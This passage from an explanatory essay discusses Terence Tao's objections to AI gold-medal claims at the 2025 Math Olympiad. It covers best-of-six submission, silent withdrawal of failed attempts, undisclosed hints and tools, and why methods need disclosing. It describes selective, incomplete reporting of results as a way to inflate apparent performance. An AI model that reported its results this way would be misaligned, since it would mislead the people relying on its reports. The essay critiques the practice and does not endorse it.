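- The leader submits only the best of the six solutions to each problem.
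- If nobody finds a satisfactory solution, the team withdraws without telling anyone.

The students still write every solution themselves, but Tao thinks that students who might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold under some of these.

Submitting the best of six attempts, for example, changes nothing that any student sees or does, yet it gives the team six chances at each problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* says that AI models often generate several solutions and choose the strongest. Silent withdrawal is harder to detect, since even a complete transcript of a successful attempt wouldn't show how many other teams had given up. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported contest result whose method the competitors hadn't disclosed in advance.

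*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but considers them important mainly for comparing models. It argues that a gold-medal score remains impressive because 99.99% of high-school students would almost always score zero even with nearly all of this help. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to know whether a model can do Olympiad mathematics at all. But the argument does not cover proof software, internet searches, or hints clear enough to earn the first point on a question, so even that reader needs to know which hints the model received.
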